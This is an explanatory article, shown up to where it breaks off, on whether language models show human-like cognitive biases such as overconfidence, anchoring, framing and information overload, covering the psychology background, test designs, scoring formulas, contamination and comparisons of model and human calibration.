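# Overconfidence, information overload and other human-like biases in language models

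## What does it mean to say that a language model has a human-like bias?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. Some of their mistakes look like ones that psychologists have documented in people for half a century, such as being certain of a wrong answer. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and asked how sure they were of every choice. The participants marked about a quarter of their answers as certain, and nearly one in five of those was wrong. One question asked whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. It filters blood, so anyone who was certain that the answer was lymph was wrong about both the spleen and their own knowledge. A language model can make the same kind of mistake when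 asked for an answer and a percentage confidence, for example by giving the wrong answer with 95% confidence.

A single confident mistake is not yet a bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistency. "Systematic" means that over many questions the errors lean one way, where random slips would roughly cancel out. (The word also has a common use for prejudice against groups of people. Researchers usually call that social bias, and it is a separate subject.)

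The definition of bias has to include a standard, because a difference between two answers doesn't show that either is biased. For confidence, the standard is accuracy, so a person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about eighty right. For the anchoring effect, in which an estimate shifts towards an arbitrary number, the standard is consistency, since the same facts should lead to the same estimate whether or not someone has just mentioned an irrelevant number. A standard is harder to set for a shopper's choices, because nobody else can say which detergent she ought to prefer, and researchers have had to use her own stated preferences.

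Falling short of a standard can also be reasonable. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether some of these errors are unavoidable, defines biases as deviations from normative reasoning but suggests that they may be the best response available to a system that has to take in information piece by piece.

### Overconfidence in people

Stated confidence is the probability that a person or model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 71 participants were right about 64% of the time and 74% sure on average, so they were overconfident by ten percentage points. Only five of them showed no overconfidence.

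Calibration is a stricter test because confidence must match accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The study's instructions describe an invented respondent who answers 100 questions and gets 72 right. His average confidence is also exactly 72%, so subtracting his accuracy from his average confidence shows no overconfidence. But he is badly calibrated. He is underconfident at the bottom of the scale, where he says 50% and is right 60% of the time, and overconfident at the top, where he says 100% and is right only 80% of the time.

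Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether people are overconfident because they do not understand what a probability scale is for. They gave about half of the participants three pages of explanation, including a comparison with a thermometer, on which 32°F should mean the same thing every time. The explanation made no measurable difference. In an earlier experiment by Koriat and the same two researchers, people became less overconfident when they had to list reasons why their answer might be wrong. These results suggest that overconfidence comes from how people search their memory for evidence rather than from misunderstanding the scale.

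"Overconfidence" covers more than one thing, however. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated three forms that earlier research had often run together:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three.
- Overplacement is thinking you did better relative to others than you did, such as guessing that your score was the best in the class when half the class beat you.
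- Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, or some similar quantity, the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

These kinds of overconfidence do not increase and decrease together. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and estimate their scores before seeing the answers. On the easy quizzes, the students scored 8.86 on average and guessed 0.22 points too low. On the hard ones, they scored 0.71 and guessed 0.79 points too high. This is an example of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Overplacement tends to show the opposite pattern. After a hard test, people overestimate their own scores but still believe that others did better.

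Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. A student arrives with an expected score $m$ and leaves the quiz with an imperfect impression $y$ of how it went. A sensible estimate of her score mixes the two:

$$E[X \mid y] = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as her impression becomes less reliable. Suppose she expected 5, gives that expectation a fifth of the weight, and has a correct impression of her score. If the quiz was hard and her impression is 1, she will estimate 1.8, which is too high. If it was easy and her impression is 9, she will estimate 8.2, which is too low. So reasonable guessing under uncertainty can produce the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy think only that people's estimates usually fall somewhere between expectation and evidence, not that people follow the formula exactly. They admit that their theory does little to explain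 when overprecision will appear.

Two cautions about method apply to any test of confidence. First, the usual design, which asks for a probability after each question, cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of one answer is both. Second, the choice of questions affects how much overconfidence appears. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that much overconfidence is an artefact of researchers picking unusually tricky questions, and that it shrinks when they draw questions at random from a familiar field. Moore and Healy accept the finding but explain it by saying that a random draw includes easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves, and that people judge their own performance better in familiar fields.

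### Information overload in people

Information overload is a decline in judgment that occurs when someone receives more information than they can use well. The standard account is an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) traces this curve to 1967 work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert, but the experiments that people disputed were by the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby.

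In the early 1970s consumer groups and officials in the United States wanted more facts on packaging, and Jacoby doubted that more would help. In one study, described in *An Exploratory Study of Consumer Psychology Using the Process Descriptive Approach* (Smyth, 1985), 153 students indicated what they looked for in a laundry detergent, which gave the researchers an "ideal brand" for each student. The students then chose among 4, 8 or 12 made-up brands, with 2, 4 or 6 facts about each, for a total of 8 to 72 facts. As the total grew, students became better at picking the brand that suited their own preferences up to a point, and then became worse. Jacoby and colleagues repeated the experiment with 192 housewives and reported the same limit in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974). In both studies the participants felt more satisfied and more certain as the information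 increased, even while their choices were getting worse.

Russo, Wilkie and Summers replied in 1974 that Jacoby had analysed his data wrongly, and that on a correct analysis more information led to better choices. Counting correct choices can mislead because a shopper who picks blindly finds the best of 4 brands a quarter of the time, but the best of 12 only a twelfth of the time. The count will therefore tend to fall as brands are added, even if nobody is overloaded.

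Later experiments found that the effect was weaker and depended on more conditions. Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, found that people were good at ignoring irrelevant facts and showed only weak signs of overload, and only when many of the facts mattered to the choice. In another of Jacoby's studies, which Smyth recounts, 60 people could look up any of 560 facts about breakfast cereals before choosing a cereal. They looked up about 11 on average, and 12 of them looked up none. By 1984 Jacoby himself had concluded that in most real situations people stop taking in information well before they are overloaded.

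Research on choice overload, where only the number of options grows, has also produced mixed results. In a famous field experiment, 30% of the shoppers who saw a table of 6 jams bought one, against 3% of those who saw 24. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of practically zero, with large differences between studies. Some of the experiments it reviews did find overload when people had to choose under time pressure, or when each option had many attributes. Eppler and Mengis call the inverted U "finally confirmed", but the consumer studies do not support so strong a claim. People do worse with more information under some conditions, mostly ones that stop them from ignoring what they do not need.

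The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has limited capacity. George Miller put that capacity at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later put it closer to four. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, still start from the premise that attention and memory are limited and that performance deteriorates when a task exceeds those limits.

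Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller began to set out in 1988, distinguishes intrinsic load from extraneous load. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the task itself, which depends on how many things a person must hold in mind together, given what they already know. Solving three equations at once has more of it than solving one. Extraneous load is difficulty that comes from how the task is presented. If a geometry problem has its diagram on one page and its measurements on another, the reader has to carry numbers back and forth, which takes up working memory even though the geometry is no harder. This distinction matters for tests of language models because extra text can hurt performance either by making the problem itself bigger or by making the same problem harder to get at. If an experiment adds both kinds of load at once, its results can't show which one caused the harm.

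### How a language model is made

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Software around the model picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word answer takes at least three hundred such steps.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, they run the model over a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code, and adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The collection contains people's knowledge and their mistakes, as well as many psychology papers about those mistakes.

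A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that does. They show it examples of good replies, adjust it towards replies that human raters prefer, and have it practise on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. Pretraining rewards text that resembles what people write, while training on ratings rewards answers that people like and training on checked tasks rewards correct answers.

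The adjustable numbers ordinarily stay fixed while the model is in use. Its information about a particular conversation comes from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces the next word, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and the model's own reply so far. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before they answer. The working becomes part of the context, so the final answer can draw on it. By late 2026, the strongest models generally work this way.

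When a language model writes "I am 90% sure", it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its reply. It also computes probabilities for the words of its answer, and its stated confidence may not match them.

### Same error, same pattern, same cause

Two thermometers hang outside a house. Both read three degrees too high on summer afternoons and are right at night. One hangs in the sun, and the other hangs next to the vent of a tumble dryer that the household runs every day after lunch. Their errors match in size and timing but have different causes, and taking more readings at the usual hours would not reveal the difference. Shading both thermometers would reveal it, because the shade would correct only the one in the sun.

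Statements that a language model is biased "like a human" can mean any of these three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model makes the same error as people, meaning that it departs from the same standard in the same direction. Supporting this claim requires an agreed standard and enough questions to show that the errors tend in one direction, usually with a second version of each question that leaves out the biasing element. *CogBias* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring biases in language models, deliberately uses "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles human bias, without making a claim about the underlying process. But it also says that the mechanisms in models and people "differ fundamentally", which is a claim about causes and would need separate evidence.

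Even the weakest claim can fail, because a model that gets a famous trick question wrong does not always give the wrong answer that people give. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) recounts an earlier study of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, in which many of the errors came from stating the wrong result after correct reasoning, or from slips in arithmetic, rather than from falling for the trick. The 2026 paper also put classic tests to the latest commercial models and did not find the bias-related errors seen in earlier studies. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that models amplify human biases, so a model's error could be in the same direction as a person's but much larger.

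A model shows the same pattern of bias as people if its error rises and falls under the same conditions as theirs. To test this, researchers have to vary a condition and compare how the error changes in people and in the model. For overconfidence, the natural condition to vary is difficulty, to see whether the gap between confidence and accuracy widens on hard questions and closes or reverses on easy ones. For information overload, it is the amount of information, with relevant and irrelevant material varied separately.

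*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where language models did not match the human pattern. Developers of sales chatbots test them on simulated shoppers, which are themselves language models. People often put off deciding when they have too many options, but the simulated shoppers kept accepting offers at the same rate, or a higher one, as the overload became severe. Li and colleagues got a human-looking decline in acceptance only by adding a separate component, with settings taken from a meta-analysis of human experiments. The comparison also depends on how strong the human evidence is, and people do not reliably show the decline either, given the near-zero average effect that Scheibehenne and colleagues found.

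The strongest claim is that the bias has the same cause in people and models. Matching curves cannot establish this, as the thermometers show. Researchers have to change the suspected cause in both, while leaving everything else alone. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did a small version of this in people with long instructions that changed their understanding of the scale. The overconfidence stayed, which made misunderstanding of the scale a much less plausible explanation. Researchers can go further with models, since they can change the training data or the model's internal workings. Overload is harder to test in people. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that no objective instrument measures it directly, so studies infer it from poorer performance or from what people report. Unless researchers measure capacity separately, saying that a judge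 did badly because the information exceeded capacity is nearly circular.

*Bias by Necessity* argues for something close to a shared cause of human and model biases. Most language models process text under causal masking, a rule that lets the model draw on earlier words but not later ones as it handles each word. The paper treats this as analogous to the way human working memory takes things in one after another. It locates the similarity at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, the problem a system has to solve, and acknowledges that the mechanisms are quite different. The position is coherent, but the paper's survey of the evidence gives some reason for doubt. It cites anchoring rates between 17% and 57% across major models. If those models share the masking rule, the rule alone cannot explain why some are so much more easily swayed than others, although differences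 between the tests may account for part of the spread.

Other work suggests that a model can acquire a human-like bias in a different way from people. One example is social proof, the tendency to favour what other people have chosen. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two models, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, reports of human behaviour that clearly contained no information about anyone's preferences. The models still leaned towards the reported behaviour. They call this faulty mimicry and conclude that a scientific paper describing a human bias can help to cause the same bias in a model's answers.

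## How are human biases tested in a language model?

Most tests of bias in language models copy the psychology experiments used to find the bias in people. Researchers write two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer, give both to the model, and check whether its answers differ.

### The control and treatment design

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests anchoring with a management decision. The model takes the role of a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, with a budget to allocate for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, it chooses an allocation level from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds only one question before the choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"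 A consistent model would choose the same option in both versions.

Tests for other biases use different pairs of prompts. In the framing effect, a choice depends on how the same facts are described. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a medical treatment described as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. *CogBias* tests whether order matters by presenting the same content forwards and then backwards.

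Each version goes to the model in a fresh conversation, so the control answer can't influence the treatment answer. A person would remember the first question, which is why psychologists often give the two versions to different groups.

A model may also answer the same question differently on each attempt, because the software picks among the likely next words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so repeating a question gives almost no new information. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero and relied on a large number of different questions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set it to 1 and averaged ten answers to each version of a question.

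### Scoring the difference

Kraishan turns the two averages into a bias score:

$$s = k\,\frac{\text{mean treatment} - \text{mean control}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answer options, and $k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way the bias would push a person. Dividing by $n-1$, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between $-1$ and 1. For example, if the mean answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without a high anchor and 6.5 with it, the score is $1.5/10 = 0.15$.

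Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers, so the same shift would score $1.5/6.5$, or about 0.23. Their formula gives 0.5 for a move from 1 to 2 and 0.1 for a move from 9 to 10, while Kraishan's formula gives 0.1 for both.

Researchers have to report both the size and the sign of the score. A model at $-0.3$ is as inconsistent as a model at $+0.3$, but only the positive score resembles the human error. Kraishan found a large framing effect that ran against the human direction, and a test that checked only for the human pattern would have recorded no bias. Averaging signed scores can also hide bias, because $+0.3$ on half the items and $-0.3$ on the rest average to zero.

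Ignoring the sign of the scores misleads in a different way, because two random answers usually differ and taking absolute values counts every difference as bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked its answers at random. Its average signed score was about zero, as it should be, but its average absolute score was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models, which made it look the most biased of all. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On Kraishan's formula with 11 options, a random picker would have an average absolute score of about 0.36 with one answer per version and about 0.11 with ten.

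A low bias score doesn't prove that a model has good judgment. The smallest model in the Malberg study, with a billion parameters, looked unusually unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

For estimates with no upper limit, such as a length or a population, there is no scale to divide by. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapts an older anchoring index to this case by comparing a high anchor with a low one:

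$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}\,/\,\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}\,/\,\text{low anchor})}$$

Jhang sets the anchors at one and a half times the true value and at the true value divided by one and a half. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7, and estimates of 110 and 90 give an index of $\ln(110/90)/\ln(150/66.7) = 0.20/0.81$, or about 0.25. This means the estimates moved a quarter as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. The index uses logarithms because 150 and 66.7 differ from 100 by the same factor but not by the same amount. It measures only the effect of the anchors, so a model that answered 300 both times would score 0 despite being badly wrong.

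### How Malberg and colleagues built their benchmark

To build a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, Malberg and colleagues ranked 188 cognitive biases from a chart by how many Google Scholar results mentioned each one in connection with management decisions. They took the top 30, replacing three they found no way to test in a language model and two near-duplicates. The selection therefore reflects the biases management researchers write about, which may not be the ones models are most prone to.

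The researchers designed a pair of templates for each bias, with gaps for the details. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied 200 scenarios: eight manager positions in each of 25 industries, with one decision per position. GPT-4o also filled most of the gaps. Where both templates had the same gap, the software copied the filling from one to the other to keep the shared details identical. Numbers such as the 87% came from a separate generator. With five tests for each combination of the 30 biases and 200 scenarios, the total is $30 \times 200 \times 5 = 30{,}000$ tests.

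The team read 300 of the tests and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. They then ran the whole set on 20 models from eight developers, for less than $800. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. GPT-4o wrote the details of the tests and was also one of the 20 models tested, but the team expects this to matter little because the templates left it little freedom.

Kraishan later drew 30 items from the benchmark, and Itzhak and colleagues used all 30 of its biases to study how training affects a model's errors.

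### Wording and option order

A difference between control and treatment answers is weak evidence of a bias if trivial rewording changes the answers just as much. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

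Some of this instability is ordinary randomness, and studies that don't measure the randomness will attribute it to the wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias, asked models the same agreement question in five equivalent phrasings, and 17.1% of the yes-or-no answers changed at least once. But some answers might have changed without any rewording, and asking five times allows more chances for a change than asking once or twice. In a matched comparison on a subset of the items, 10.5% of the answers changed across three different phrasings, and 6.25% changed across three identical ones. Rewording had an effect, but more than half of the instability occurred without it.

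Wording may be the larger problem for tests of cognitive bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) summarises a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, phrasing contributed more uncertainty than random variation between answers did, and many effects that looked solid failed a stricter test across phrasings.

Prompt length can also confound the comparison. In the anchoring example, the treatment prompt has one more question than the control, so part of the shift could come from the extra question rather than from the 87%. Adding an equally long question without a number to the control would separate the two effects.

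To keep irrelevant details of a prompt from skewing the results, researchers usually vary those details and average over the variations. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists on 220 decision scenarios, generated controlled variations of each prompt, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Lin notes that averaging removes a formatting effect only to the extent that the effect pushes answers equally in both directions.

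### Repeated answers are not participants

Lin warns researchers who ask a model the same question a thousand times not to analyse the answers as if they came from a thousand people. The answers all come from the same parameters and training, so they show precisely how that model responds to that prompt but very little about other prompts or models.

The strength of a result can depend on what is counted as an independent observation. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models but used only five items for each bias, and treated the item as the unit of evidence. One of the biases was escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. All seven models leaned away from it. Tested over the five items, the effect had a $t$ value (its size relative to its uncertainty) of 2.8, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If Kraishan had counted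 all 85 combinations of model, setting and item as independent, $t$ would have been about 6.3 and the result would have looked conclusive.

Bose's study has a more severe version of the same limit. It included 41,904 trials, but some experiments used only one scenario per condition, and more trials on one scenario can't show what would happen in another.

Treating repeated samples from one model as a population can create the appearance of a bias. In the false consensus effect, people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose tested for it by asking a model for a preference and for the percentage of others who would agree, then comparing that percentage with the actual share among repeated samples of the same model. The samples were nearly unanimous, while the model's estimates were modest majorities, as one would expect among people. The model therefore seemed to underestimate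 agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, the reverse of the human effect. Bose rejects the result as an artefact and proposes comparing the estimates with an outside population.

A released model is only one of several models that the same training could have produced. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the later training of the same models with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Bias scores varied somewhat between runs, slightly more than factual knowledge did. Showing how a kind of training affects bias therefore requires more than one training run.

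*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, and naming the main comparisons before collecting any data. Model answers cost so little that a researcher can try dozens of prompts and report the one that worked. In October 2026, before the main data collection, Jhang published a plan with 45 tests. Eleven came out in the predicted direction, and only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful.

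### No people on the same items

To say that a model errs as people do, a researcher needs to know how people answer the same questions. Many studies take the human figure from older experiments with different questions. Bose, for instance, compares models with a human anchoring index of about 0.49 from published work. Kraishan's finding that models lean in the opposite direction from people also depends on borrowed figures, because the benchmark's $k$ values come from the research literature. People, too, might behave unexpectedly on those five vignettes about managers.

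The gap is most serious for the claim that models show the same pattern as people, because that claim is about interactions as opposed to main effects. A main effect is a shift in the answers, such as higher estimates after a high anchor. An interaction is a change in the size of that shift under some other condition, such as a smaller shift among experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications by Cui and colleagues of dozens of published psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions.

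To avoid testing a model against human answers it may have seen in training, researchers can recruit people and collect new ones. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) did this for framing and for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. It collected the human answers in 2025, after its models' training data ended in September 2024, so the models could not have learned those answers. The training data could still have included descriptions of both biases.

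### When the "biased" answer is reasonable

The design assumes that the added element is irrelevant, but sometimes it isn't. Bose tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On general-knowledge questions, the anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, such as those of a made-up commodity, it was about 0.95, meaning the model more or less repeated the anchor. The anchor was the only information the model had about these quantities, and Bose accepts that using it may have been rational. Neither set of questions produced the human pattern, in which people know something about the answer but still drift towards the anchor. Testing for that would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

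Jhang presents the same number in two ways, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A good judge who is unsure of the answer should follow the reliable source and ignore the generator, so the difference between the indices for the two versions shows whether the number's source affects the model's answers. However, if the model can already answer correctly without the number, its answer can reasonably stay the same in both versions, and a difference of zero is not a fault.

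Models may also infer more from a treatment than the researcher intended. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model judged whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, and at first the predicted chance of a purchase went up with the price. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt held them constant but made them unnaturally prominent. Gui and Toubia got sensible results by telling the model explicitly that the price change was experimental. This approach also has a drawback, because models are trained on a lot of text about experiments.

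### What does passing a classic puzzle show?

A test is contaminated if the test itself, or writing about it, was in the model's training data. This is almost certain for a famous experiment, and it can make the model appear more or less biased than it is.

Bose shows how naming a well-known experiment in the prompt might produce a bias. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the actors. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a text version with five scripted peers. When the prompt described it as a routine group task, the model never followed the majority. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority 83% of the time, and some replies stated the correct answer before giving the majority's.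 In a version with invented symbols in place of lines, the model followed the majority 39% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment hardly changed the answers of two smaller models from Meta.

gpt-oss-120B was most likely reproducing descriptions of Asch's participants from its training data. But the prompt included the word "conformity", which may have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the test a wrong label, such as calling a conformity test an anchoring study. This would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has tried it on this test yet.

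Contamination can also hide a weakness, because a model can repeat a puzzle's published answer without solving it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested eight commercial models from early 2026, each with and without written reasoning, on discrete probability problems. These models no longer fail the classic tests, but the study also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that changed the story and kept the same probability structure. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on every famous paradox except Simpson's paradox. On the disguised versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

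That figure is rough. The stronger models sometimes recognised the original puzzle despite its new story, which would make the drop too small. A new story can also make a problem harder to follow, which would make the drop too large, and the study left out one pair for this kind of reason. A second comparison also shows a drop, but its two sets of problems differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning switched on, scored 0.84. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores will become outdated sooner than the method.

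One of the problems goes further and changes the Monty Hall puzzle so that the contestant should stay instead of switching. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the new version, there are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, because the billionaire who lost it would pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one.

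In this version of the puzzle, the contestant wants the valuable sheep, and the host has opened another door to reveal the ordinary one. She should stay with her door, but several models told her to switch. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if she had picked the valuable one, but there was only a half chance of that if she had picked the car. Her door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car.

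A model that answers the original puzzle correctly may thus have either worked out the answer or remembered it, and only a changed version of the puzzle can help to show which. A correct answer also gives little evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of task. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, but that answers to questions about preferences become more like people's as models advance.

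The models that got the sheep puzzle wrong gave the correct solution to a different puzzle. This also differs from the usual human error in the original puzzle, which is to think that switching makes no difference because two doors are left.

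## How overconfident are language models compared with people?

When people and language models answer the same questions, the models are often more overconfident, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. The difference varies widely with the model and the difficulty of the questions, and some 2026 models are underconfident on easy questions. It also depends on the measure, since the same judge can look almost perfectly calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

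### Two measures of the same answers

Suppose that a judge, either a person or a model, answers $n$ questions. As a formula, the judge's overconfidence is:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which is why the invented respondent in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's instructions showed no overconfidence.

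Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps such errors from cancelling. Researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then ignore the signs of the gaps and average them, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$.

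A judge might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 48 right, then give 40 answers at 60% confidence and get 32 right. Average confidence is 78% and 80 of the 100 answers are right, so overconfidence is −2 points and the judge looks slightly underconfident. But accuracy is 80% in both groups, so the judge is 10 points overconfident in the first and 20 points underconfident in the second. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14$ points.

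This judge's confidence is also useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because its answers at 90% confidence are right no more often than those at 60%. Calibration error doesn't measure this. If the judge had said 80% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would have been just as useless. Researchers instead use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5, which is this judge's score, means it doesn't separate them at all.

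Calibration errors from different studies are only roughly comparable because they depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between confidence groups. Small groups also raise the measured error, since even a well-calibrated judge's accuracy on five answers will usually differ from their stated confidence by chance.

### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people and models the same yes-or-no questions. They wanted questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, so they took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and combined them using rules of logic. For example, if the database places the novelist Haruki Murakami in Kyoto, and Kyoto in Japan, the software can derive that Murakami is in Japan. GPT-4o then turned the derived facts into 10,000 questions.

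Five models answered all of them and gave the probability that each answer was right. For the human comparison, 588 people recruited online answered ten questions each from a subset of 2,000 that the team had checked by hand. A bonus scheme made honest confidence the most profitable kind. On that subset, the results were:

| Judge | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
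| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| o1 (OpenAI, an early reasoning model) | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human participants but over six times as overconfident. Four of the five models had almost the same average confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 81%, so a user could not have used confidence to tell the good models from the bad one.

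GPT-3.5's 60-point figure is probably inflated. Random guessing would get half of the questions right, so a score of 35% means that something about the questions drew the model towards the wrong answer. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about tests of people. The human figure is, if anything, slightly too high. Sun and colleagues left out 43 people who, on at least half of their questions, gave a confidence below 50%, which makes no sense when there are only two possible answers. Including them would have brought average confidence closer to accuracy.

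The study also measured how accuracy changed with confidence. For a calibrated judge, accuracy falls by ten points when confidence falls by ten, which is a slope of 1. The slope for people was about 0.5. They were right 81% of the time when they were 100% sure and 54% of the time when they were 50% sure, so they were 19 points overconfident at the top of the scale and slightly underconfident at the bottom.

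The slope of accuracy against confidence was 2.57 for GPT-4o and 2.77 for o1. When GPT-4o was completely sure, it was right about 80% of the time, much like the human participants. At 90% confidence, its accuracy on the fitted line is only about 54%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 20 points to 36 as the model appears to become more cautious.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who know least about a subject overrate themselves most. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out. A simpler explanation for the steep slope is that GPT-4o's confidence stayed in a narrow band around 94% while its accuracy varied much more from question to question. That difference in range produces a steep slope whatever the reason confidence varied so little. People, by contrast, spread their confidence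 over a wider range than their accuracy justified. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, had a slope of 0.67, so not all language models have steep slopes.

In this experiment, people and the better models made the same error when they were certain, but their errors followed different patterns when they were less confident. They were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between average human and model confidence across questions was only 0.08.

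### What happens when people see a model's answer

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's overconfidence spreads to its users. The 1,161 people in the analysis answered ten questions and then had a chance to revise their answers. A control group saw nothing new. A second group saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third group saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence.

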